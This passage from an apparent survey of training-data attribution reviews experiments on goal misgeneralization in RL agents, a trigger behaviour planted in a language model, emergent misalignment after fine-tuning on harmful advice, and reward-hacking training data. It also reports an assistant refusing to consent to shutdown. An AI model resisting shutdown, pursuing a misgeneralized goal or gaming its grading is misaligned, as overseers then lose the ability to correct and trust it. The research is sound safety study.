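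2. Subtract from the first list the part that points in the same direction as the second. If the lists are θ₁ and θ₂, the remainder is θ₁ − (θ₁ · θ₂)θ₂.
3. Find the weighted combinations of training examples that account for most of the variation among these remainders.
4. For each combination, collect the test images whose remainders match it most closely.

The coin game with objects of different sizes illustrates the subtraction. Level A had a large coin and level B had a large wall. Scaled to length 1, the gradient similarities are 0.92 for A and 0.39 for B in the coin-following model, and the reverse in the wall-following model. Subtracting the part that the coin-following model's scores share with the wall-following model's leaves 0.63 for A and −0.27 for B, so the level with the large coin stands out.

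In one experiment, the researchers compared image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. The method returned one group of test images that showed spiders on webs. They guessed that the classifiers trained with augmentation relied more on webs, and tested this by laying a web pattern over other images. At 30% opacity, the web raised confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points in the classifiers trained with augmentation and by 1 point in those trained without it.

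They confirmed five other guesses the same way. The table gives the average change in confidence, in percentage points, after adding each feature to test images. The size of the effect depends on how large or visible the added feature is.

| Added feature | Predicted class | Procedure with the larger effect | Other procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | With augmentation: +11 | Without: +1 |
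| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | With augmentation: +14 | Without: +2 |
| Yellow patch | Land bird | No earlier training: +12 | Earlier training on ImageNet: −4 |
| Human face | Land bird | Earlier training on ImageNet: +4 | No earlier training: −1 |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | Small steps, large batches: +14 | Large steps, small batches: +9 |
| Rectangles | Truck | Small steps, large batches: +7 | Large steps, small batches: +2 |

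People did much of this work. They chose the two procedures, compared each group with random images of the same class, named what the group had in common, and designed an edit to test the guess. Software can help with the naming. For the group behind the yellow patch, an image-and-text model called CLIP suggested "yellow", "canary" and "lemon". For the group behind the human face, it suggested "florists", "florist" and "faces", and a person still had to recognize that faces mattered and florists probably did not.

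The groups that people inspected were test images, not training examples, and training examples gave the main clue in only one case. The dog photographs were too small for the researchers to see what the images had in common, so the researchers looked for training images that influenced the dog predictions under only one procedure. These included black-and-white images from other classes, which suggested the black-and-white patch.

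Shah and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only test images on which both procedures gave the same answer, and they still found similar differences. This supports the main objection to the underdetermination argument, because attribution scores on ordinary queries revealed differences that the answers did not.

But researchers tested each guess on edited images, without using attribution. The results are also averages over many training runs and do not describe any particular classifier. Nobody knew all the differences between the procedures in advance, so the six confirmed guesses do not show how many the method missed.

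### Removing a pattern from the training text

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores point to the right training text. They removed all the sentences they could find with a particular property from a language model's training data, then trained a second model on the rest. They selected queries that only the original model answered correctly. The removed sentences had apparently helped it answer these queries, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

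The researchers studied four grammatical patterns, using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Each query was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model was correct if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The table shows accuracy with and without the removed sentences, and the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern. The scores come from K-FAC, the best of three influence methods on these patterns. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

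| Correct and incorrect sentences | Accuracy, full and filtered data | Top ten containing the pattern, K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 85.5% | Lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 50.9% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 50.4% | About the same |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 30.3% | 100% |

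BM25 scored perfectly on the last pattern because a word search was bound to find the right sentences. The researchers had identified those sentences by searching for words such as "himself", and the two sentences in each pair differ only in that word.

K-FAC's low score on the same pattern may not be a failure. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Most of the top-ranked sentences without the full pattern contained a similar clue. The percentages measure only how often a method finds sentences with the pattern, not how often it finds sentences that taught the model the pattern.

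To obtain these rankings, Sindlinger and colleagues compared the influence of each training sentence on the correct and incorrect versions of the query:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻),

where I is the influence score, z is a training sentence, s⁺ is the correct version and s⁻ is the incorrect one. A training sentence about boys getting hurt may make both versions more likely, in which case most of its effect cancels out. What remains should reflect the choice between "himself" and "herself".

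This contrast recovered substantially more of the relevant sentences than a ranking based on the correct version alone for the patterns involving "himself" and "anymore", but it made little difference for the other two. To use it, an investigator must write an alternative answer that differs from the correct one in the right way. The contrast works much like a separating case and requires the same prior knowledge of what to separate.

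The examples also don't show how general the pattern the model learned is. Among the largest model's top-ranked sentences with a reflexive pronoun, 96.3% had the same pronoun as the query. The model may have learned a separate pattern for each pronoun, or it may have learned a general rule even though sentences with the same pronoun had the largest effect. Training the model on text with every reflexive except "himself" removed, then testing it on "himself", would help distinguish these possibilities.

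Attribution did worse on facts than on grammar. The best results were 35% for a model trained on a large collection of openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These are far better than chance, since sentences about any one fact are very rare. The earlier finding that only 19% of top-ranked sentences named both entities in a fact comes from the Wikipedia model. Some of the other sentences stated the same relation about different entities, such as the capital of Germany instead of France.

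BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, partly because it was used to compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one. When "Paris is in France" is compared with "Paris is in Germany", the shared words drop out and BM25 searches for little more than "France". It did substantially better when it used only the correct sentence.

The low figures for facts may also reflect a problem with the test. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on facts with enough support by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained without those sentences lost 261 facts that the original had learned, but it also gained 158 that the original had got wrong. Some of the 261 losses may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. If so, removing the sentences did not cause those losses, and no attribution method should have found the sentences. Sindlinger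 and colleagues trained each model with only one seed, so they could not measure this variation.

They also cite evidence that scoring influence on an internal concept, instead of on the loss, can recover a target trait more directly.

### Reading a strategy off the top documents

Two studies of large language models inferred general strategies from influential documents. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* examined models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were about unrelated subjects, including bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal faces separation from its crew, and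 a story about a man close to death in the desert.

The researchers concluded that such behavior comes from imitating examples in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. To check that their method could detect direct copying, they also used a famous quotation as a query. The top passages contained that quotation, but the top passages for the refusal contained no such match.

This makes copying an unlikely explanation, but the scores do not establish imitation. The scores are only estimates that training on these passages made the refusal more likely. Readers have to infer that the passages mattered because they share a theme of survival. Even if that is right, the model might have learned from such stories to pursue its own survival, not just to imitate their characters. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the model in situations where imitating a fictional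 computer and actually preventing a shutdown require different actions.

The same study came closer to discovery with a pattern involving word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. The researchers noticed this by reading the passages, then tested it with artificial passages about invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewording this sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence considerably, and deleting the description of the office then made no further difference.

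The effect was similar for translation. A passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order lowered this to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

These artificial passages can distinguish a rule about facts from a rule about word order, because the two rules predict different effects for them. But the influence function only estimated what would happen if the model trained on these passages, which it never did. The researchers warn that real training could generalize across word orders in ways the formula misses. A direct test would be to train a model on the reversed sentence and then ask it who the first president of Astrobia was.

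In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers or by applying a general procedure. They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions about arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

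A document's influence on one mathematical question usually predicted its influence on others of the same type, even when the questions used different numbers. This was not true of most factual questions. The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for each question and found the answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

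For questions about slopes, the top 100 documents often explained how to calculate a slope, in math notation or code. At least one such document appeared for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models apply procedures learned from documents that use similar reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents missing from their sample of 5 million training documents. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank in the top 500.

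Documents about slopes share more than a procedure. The scores covered the model's whole written solution, so a document could also rank highly by making a phrase or layout more likely. Ruis and colleagues tested this with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between these questions' scores. They still attribute some of the original correlation to the solutions' format, but think the procedure explains most of it.

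The results are good evidence against simple retrieval but weaker evidence that a model learned the general rule for slopes, because the influential documents can state that rule even if the model learned only part of it. None of the mathematical questions had a fractional answer, so a procedure that works only for whole-number answers would also fit all the slope questions. A question with a fractional answer would help distinguish that procedure from the general rule.

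Retraining could test the other half of the claim, that the documents matter because they explain the procedure. Ruis and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing influential documents from its fine-tuning data, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. That supports the influence scores, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the documents. A more specific test would remove explanations of how to calculate slopes from one copy of the training data, remove equally influential documents without such explanations from another, and train a model on each. If the procedure is what matters, the model trained without the explanations should do worse than the other on slopes with new numbers, including fractions, but about as well on other arithmetic.

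## Can attribution expose a wrong goal in a reinforcement-learning agent?

Unlike the language models in the previous section, which learned from existing documents, a reinforcement-learning agent generates much of its own training data by acting. People most want to know which goal it learned. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

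An agent with a misgeneralized goal acts competently in a new setting but scores badly, even though the reward is correct. This differs from incompetence, where the agent no longer does anything sensible, and from a badly specified reward, where the agent scores well by doing something its designers did not want.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose failures illustrate the difference between incompetence and a wrong goal. The agent earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which changed each episode. During training, a bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and collected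 one penalty after another, even though its input included the penalties. The rules "follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had both fit the agent's training, but they required different behavior with the second bot.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

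One test for a wrong goal compares two explanations of an agent's behavior, that it is pursuing a goal or that it is only reacting in a fixed way to what is in front of it. Each possible goal and each way of reacting is assigned a probability in advance. If the agent earns low reward but its behavior is, on average, more probable under the first explanation, it has a misgeneralized goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing some goal, while one that wandered until it hit a familiar route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

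### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is the coin game from earlier sections, in which the agent ran past the coin once the researchers moved it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and it still did so competently when the coin was placed at random.

The paper shows the failure rates only in a graph. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and give exact figures from 50,000 test levels, although they score the agent differently. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper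 to promote their company's proprietary remedy, but these figures are for an ordinary agent without it.

Langosco and colleagues also found out which wrong goal the agent had learned. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there. This supports "move right" over "go to the wall". Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. In 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

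Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further, but they tested no shares between 0% and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested smaller shares of separating levels in three maze games, starting from 0.001%. With standard training, the wrong goal persisted until the share reached about 1% in one game and 10% in the other two.

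They also explain why a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose the reward for each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separates the two goals. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average reward and α ≤ ε, the wrong goal can survive.

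In CoinRun, the loss is even smaller than α, because Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed only about 41% of the randomly placed coins. If 2% of training levels had such coins, a similar agent would miss them in about 0.8% of all levels (0.02 × 0.41). Langosco and colleagues' result shows that a loss this small can be enough to change what the agent learns, so the theorem describes only a risk.

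### What attribution might return

No study appears to have applied training-data attribution to a CoinRun agent with a wrong goal, so the following reasoning is untested. Suppose the query is the agent's decision to run right, past a coin. The method scores individual training records, each containing a situation, a move and the move's advantage, which is an estimate of how much better or worse than expected the move turned out.

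If no levels separate the goals "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "move right", the most supportive records would show moves to the right that paid off in levels with the coin at the end. These records fit all three goals equally well. The earlier calculation with coins and walls of different sizes suggests that the ranking might contain a clue about which object matters. But comparing sizes would probably not reveal "move right", because that goal doesn't involve an object.

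Now suppose 20 of the 100,000 levels have the coin somewhere else, too few to change the agent's goal. Attribution may work best in this case. When the agent runs past the coin to the wall, it gets nothing where it previously earned 10 points. Its last moves therefore turn out much worse than expected, and records of moves with such unexpected results tend to have large gradients. These records could rank among those that most reduce the agent's tendency to run right, and someone reading them would see a wall with no coin beside it.

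But based on Armstrong and colleagues' figures, the agent would run into the coin anyway in roughly 12 of the 20 levels. Those records would show rewarded moves to the right, so they would support the wrong goal. Whether a level provides evidence against "move right" therefore depends partly on how the agent plays it.

With 2,000 such levels, the agent would probably pursue the coin, so the investigator would have to ask about a different decision, such as the agent's choice to turn back for a coin it had passed. The top records might well show other turns toward coins, which would help confirm that the separating levels taught the agent to seek them. The leave-one-out effects would still be close to zero, as they were for the copied training cases. There would also be little left to expose, since the agent would have learned the intended goal.

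*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the learned goal can also vary with the random seed. Agents with different seeds train on different data, unlike the copies of the BERT classifier, so two agents' goals may differ because of their starting weights, their data or both.

Another way to find separating levels without knowing which wrong goal to look for is to search for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that do this. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is not in its usual place, so these methods select those levels and train the agent on them. In most of the experiments, this prevented goal misgeneralization with fewer separating levels than standard training needed.

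One version succeeded even when the original levels included no separating levels, as long as its random edits could create them. But the search needs a correct reward in unusual levels and a good estimate of the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one method do worse than standard training.

### Two ways to remove an experience

Removing an example from a fixed dataset leaves the other examples unchanged, but removing an experience in reinforcement learning changes the agent, which may then act differently and collect different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two questions about the effect of such a removal. Replay asks what happens if the changed agent trains on the later data as recorded. Intervention asks what happens if the history is kept only up to the removed experience and the changed agent then collects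 its own data.

The answers can be very different. Suppose an agent accidentally picks up an out-of-the-way coin, which raises its chance of detouring for a coin from 0% to 10%. In the next round it passes 1,000 coins and detours for 100 of them. Each detour raises the chance by another 0.5 percentage points, so the agent ends at 60%.

Under replay without the accident, the agent still trains on the 100 recorded detours and ends at 50%, so the accident seems to account for 10 points. Under intervention, the agent never makes a detour, collects no such coins and ends at 0%, so the accident accounts for all 60 points.

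Rege proves a general version of this split for small changes in an experience's weight:

I_int(h) = E[I_rep | h] + Σ_c Q̇(c | h) F(θ(h, c)).

I_int and I_rep are the experience's influence under intervention and under replay, and h is the history up to and including the experience. Each c is a possible continuation, Q̇ is the rate at which its probability changes with the experience's weight, and F measures the agent that results. Replay leaves out the sum, which can reverse the sign of the influence, so an experience that seems harmful under replay may be helpful under intervention.

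Better replay calculations cannot always fix this. Rege constructs environments where even knowing the effect of replaying every possible continuation would not determine the effect of intervention. The problem is solvable if the agent affects later data only through its actions, as in CoinRun, where the levels do not depend on the agent's parameters. An investigator can then reweight the recorded continuations by how likely the changed agent would have been to take the same actions.

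The record may not contain the right continuations. In the example, the changed agent would pass all 1,000 coins. The original agent had a 90% chance of passing each one, so its chance of passing all of them was 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. No realistic record would include such a run. However, Rege shows that for small enough training steps, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the step size, as long as the agent keeps some chance of choosing each action.

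### Exact replay of a driving agent

Replay can be exact for a simple enough agent. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a simulated driving agent that uses a table with a separate value estimate for each action in each situation. They recorded every update, then repeated the training from the same starting table with some updates changed.

On the full route, the original agent reached its destination from 33 of 40 starting positions. When the researchers removed every update involving a collision, a road departure or a smaller hazard from the final 1,200 episodes, the agent never reached its destination. The result was the same when they kept those updates but removed the penalties. But in three of the six training stages, the same changes made little difference.

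Irfan and colleagues also examined 47 decisions that the altered agents made shortly before failing. In 46 cases, changing a small group of bad experiences, usually just one, made the original agent choose the failing action. For example, the original agent braked and steered left at one point because it had once gone straight there and left the road. It went straight when they removed that episode but not when they removed only the penalty, so how the episode ended also mattered.

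This explanation is much more specific than a list of similar records, but it depends on how the agent stores what it learns. An entry in the table covers only situations that match on seven features, such as speed and distance to an object. The researchers chose those features, which determined much of how the agent could generalize. A neural network can apply one experience to many situations, and the difficulty in CoinRun is finding out which ones. The method also applies only to the replay question, because it does not model how the agent would have explored without the bad experiences.

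### Attribution within one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid most of the problem of changing data by looking at one round of training at a time. Their method is for PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a batch of records and then trains on it for several steps. While those steps last the data are fixed, so the researchers can use a version of TracIn:

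I(z) = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ)ᵀ ∇P(θⱼ, z).

Here z is a record, the sum covers the training steps in the round that used it, and P is the objective that PPO increases. The function f is what the investigator wants to explain, and Hu and colleagues offer two choices:

- The action target, log π(a | s), is the log-probability that the agent takes action a in situation s.
- The return target averages log π(a | s) × A(s, a) over recent play, where A is the estimated advantage. It increases when better-than-average actions become more likely.

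The method worked well for finding records that interfered with learning. Many of the most harmful ones had badly wrong advantage estimates, as when the agent had recorded a good move as bad. Removing harmful records made training faster.

Attribution is less suited to finding a wrong goal. If no training level separates moving right from pursuing the coin, the return target cannot favor either goal. The action target can be used to examine a move past a coin, but only in one situation and with records from one training round. The agent may have learned the goal in a much earlier round. In a driving game, Hu and colleagues found that the top-scoring records for one behavior came to share a recognizable situation midway through training. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and the top records showed no clear pattern.

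Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose replacing the single action with a measure of behavior across many situations. For CoinRun, this could be the average probability of moving right when the coin is on the left. Such a measure is more closely related to the agent's goal than a single action is, but Rachum and colleagues have not tested the idea. An investigator would also have to choose the situations, and one who has thought of putting the coin on the left can simply watch where the agent goes.

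The other main limitation is that the scores leave out everything that happens after the round. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows a record's effect through later rounds, including its effect on the data the agent collects. In a game about landing a spacecraft, it found that some records looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on two simulated robots by removing groups of records, retraining for two rounds and letting the changed agent collect new data. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was weak, at 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, though higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the effect on data collection made almost no difference, but they caution that this may not hold everywhere. In the example of the accidental coin, that effect accounted for 50 of the 60 points. Two rounds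 of retraining also give a change in behavior little time to build up.

### A planted behavior in a language model

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which experiences had caused a behavior. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, then tested attribution on the model using evaluation software called BehaviorTrace. The model had learned to write the meaningless string "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz".

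Ten ordinary training examples first gave the model a tendency to do this, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. At each step, the model wrote groups of four responses to prompts, and training favored the responses with above-average rewards for their group. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, half the responses could earn a large bonus for containing the string. Attribution should find the rollouts (responses together with their rewards) that received this bonus.

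A removal test confirmed that such rollouts cause the behavior. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that produced the string by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points for the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random had no effect. The test used earlier runs with a very similar setup, in which the bonus applied throughout training.

Nautiyal then compared targeted attribution methods, which search for gradients that point toward the behavior, with a control that ranks rollouts only by gradient size. The control uses no information about which behavior the investigator is asking about.

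| Result | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible rollouts found, best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Responsible rollouts found, gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Responsible rollouts found, chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Ranking within a group, targeted method | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Ranking within a group, gradient size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

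The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the control, gradient size alone, did better than they did on two of the three seeds. Gradient size did well because of how the algorithm uses rewards. If all four responses in a group get the same reward, none is above average and the group produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients, whatever behavior the bonus encouraged.

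These rankings also used one combined gradient for each step, so they could not distinguish rollouts from the same step. Among the early steps that produced a gradient, every method performed about as well as a random ranking.

The last two rows come from a finer test that computed a separate gradient for each response. Each figure is the probability that a method ranks a response with the string above one without it from the same group, so 0.5 is chance. The figures include a correction for fluency, because by this stage the model wrote the string so readily that responses without it were unusual. The targeted method and gradient size each beat chance on two seeds, but not the same two. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the seed 1 model, the targeted method's score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, no longer clearly better than chance.

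Nautiyal compared the gradient from only the tokens that spell the string with a target built from places where the string appeared in real responses. The cosine similarity was positive for all three seeds (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295). With a target built by putting the string at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. A few tokens therefore carried the signal, but the rest of a long response could outweigh it. Scoring short passages instead of whole responses may work better, though this has only been tried on a single planted string.

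The study also covers only one model and one training algorithm, and its finer test covers only one stage of training. That test tried only one of the targeted methods, and it used newly generated responses because the logs did not include the original text. The results are good evidence that attribution needs a gradient-size control and several seeds, but they do not show that it must fail in reinforcement learning.

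Even a perfect score would not have shown which rule the model learned. The responsible rollouts fit both "write the string after 'frobnitz'" and "write the string after any unfamiliar word", and a prompt with a different made-up word would distinguish the two. The planted string was also unusually easy to look for, since a text search could find nearly all the rollouts that contained it. No similar search could identify an agent's tendency to run right, because the same moves appear in the records of an agent whose goal is the coin.

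## Can attribution explain broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning?

The string that Nautiyal planted appeared in the training responses. But fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can also produce behavior that appears nowhere in the data. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning the language model GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names made it answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Each example asked for a bird species, and the answer was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used.

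One can describe these answers at several levels of generality, as Stone argued about the snail. The table shows what four candidate rules predict for two questions outside the training data.

| Candidate rule | "Name a fish" | "Name a recent invention" |
|---|---|---|
| Give outdated names for birds | Current name | Modern invention |
| Give outdated names for animals | Outdated name | Modern invention |
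| Write in the language of 1838 | Outdated name | Modern invention, in old-fashioned words |
| Answer as if it were 1838 | Outdated name | An early telegraph |

All 208 examples fit all four rules. The reported behavior fits the last rule best, but the researchers learned that by asking the model about other subjects. Attribution could confirm that the bird names caused the behavior, but the names would not show how far the behavior extends.

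The effect also depends on the model and on the rest of the data. Betley and colleagues found it to be much weaker in open-weight models, whose parameters are public. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an outdated name. The model then showed a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael's questions on other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name that is still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the persona remained rare for other names.

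Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. To illustrate it with numbers from the coin game, suppose the request for a bird is three times as prominent in the input as the name Michael, as the wall was relative to the coin. If every example contains both, gradient descent from zero gives the request most of the credit for the persona. When Michael asks about something else, the persona has a strength of only 0.1. Adding an example where Alice asks for a bird and gets a modern bird name shifts all the credit to Michael's name, and that strength rises to 1.

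In this calculation, removing the modern names lowers the persona's strength from 1 to 0.1, and removing the outdated names lowers it to 0. Accurate group scores would therefore give modern bird names much of the credit for an answer in the style of 1838. The modern names matter because they are separating cases, which rule out "give everyone outdated names" and leave "give Michael outdated names", but few people would guess this from reading them.

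### Harmful advice and the persona explanation

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the original experiment (Betley et al., early 2025), models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued for enslaving humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The code alone therefore does not determine what a model learns from it.

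One popular explanation is that models learn to represent many kinds of character from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthens a villainous one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in four open-weight models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that people can often label. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of general questions, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on harmless advice on the same subjects.

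Strengthening a single feature in an ordinary model could have an even larger effect. Strengthening one that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" raised the rate to 62%. Weakening a different feature in misaligned models lowered it to about 1%. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

These results show that such features can control the behavior, but it is less clear that one villainous persona explains it. The features that fine-tuning changed most were not the ones that produced the most misalignment when strengthened. The features that did produce misalignment also produced different kinds, including fantasies of being worshipped and rigid views about gender. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that the behavior appears because fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Vetter and colleagues found some support for both explanations, since fine-tuning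 strengthened features for manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features for refusal and safety.

They also looked for where the persona features came from by ranking a million web documents by how strongly each activated them. The top documents often described villains, domination and abuse. But fine-tuning on human-written documents of this kind never raised misalignment above 4.6%, and the run that reached that rate also made 32% of the answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with far fewer incoherent answers. For the largest model, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents under the same conditions.

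The villainous content therefore made a difference, but only in a suitable form. Someone who concluded from the top documents that stories about villains make a model villainous would have predicted the first result wrongly. The ranking also measured how strongly documents activate a feature, not how they affected training. Nobody knows whether the four models had trained on these documents.

### Removing the most influential advice

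Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated effects on training directly. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 general questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence on this behavior, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained the model with 12 seeds.

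| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores also distinguished examples in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each, misalignment generally rose with the scores. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth.

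This is good evidence that the scores predict the effects of training. The scores also reflect more than visible harmfulness, because removing the advice that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate.

But Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. They had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but these correlations were moderate. Choosing training data by the ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

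The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering with OLMo's own. A property of the advice that explained its influence on one model might therefore not explain its influence on another.

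The experiment gave the researchers some control over the behavior but did not show which rule the model had learned. Every example fits the rules "give bad career advice", "give bad advice about anything" and "act like a villain". The researchers had already ruled out the first using the general questions, and filtering the data did not help them choose between the other two.

Some examples may be influential simply because they teach the narrow task well. Training on the least influential fifth of the data lowered the rate of bad career advice itself from about 95% to just under 80%. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that narrow and broad rates rise and fall together. Across many training settings, and even across model families, they roughly follow

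Φ⁻¹(broad rate) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(narrow rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a and b are constants. If b were 1, a fall in the narrow rate from 95% to 80% would go with a fall in the broad rate from 45% to about 18%. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the training settings, not the examples, so it is unknown whether the same line applies to filtered data. Comparing filtered models with equal narrow rates would show whether influential examples favor a broader rule or just teach the narrow one more strongly.

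Filtering out harmful examples and replacing them with harmless ones can also increase misalignment when examples interact. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 970 examples of reward hacking, meaning answers that exploit the way a task is graded. The system prompt stated that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Replacing 80% of the examples with ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt raised this to 15.7%.

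### Attribution to a concept

A single harmful answer has many properties besides being harmful, including its subject and wording, and influence rankings often pick up on these. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the answer with a direction v in the model's internal activity that represents a concept such as "evil". If a(x) is the activity at one layer for input x, the strength of the concept is f_v(x) = v · a(x). Apart from its sign, the score of training example z is

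∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is the ordinary influence function with the gradient of the query's loss replaced by the gradient of the concept's strength. With a minus sign in front, it estimates how fast the concept's strength would rise as z's weight in training increased.

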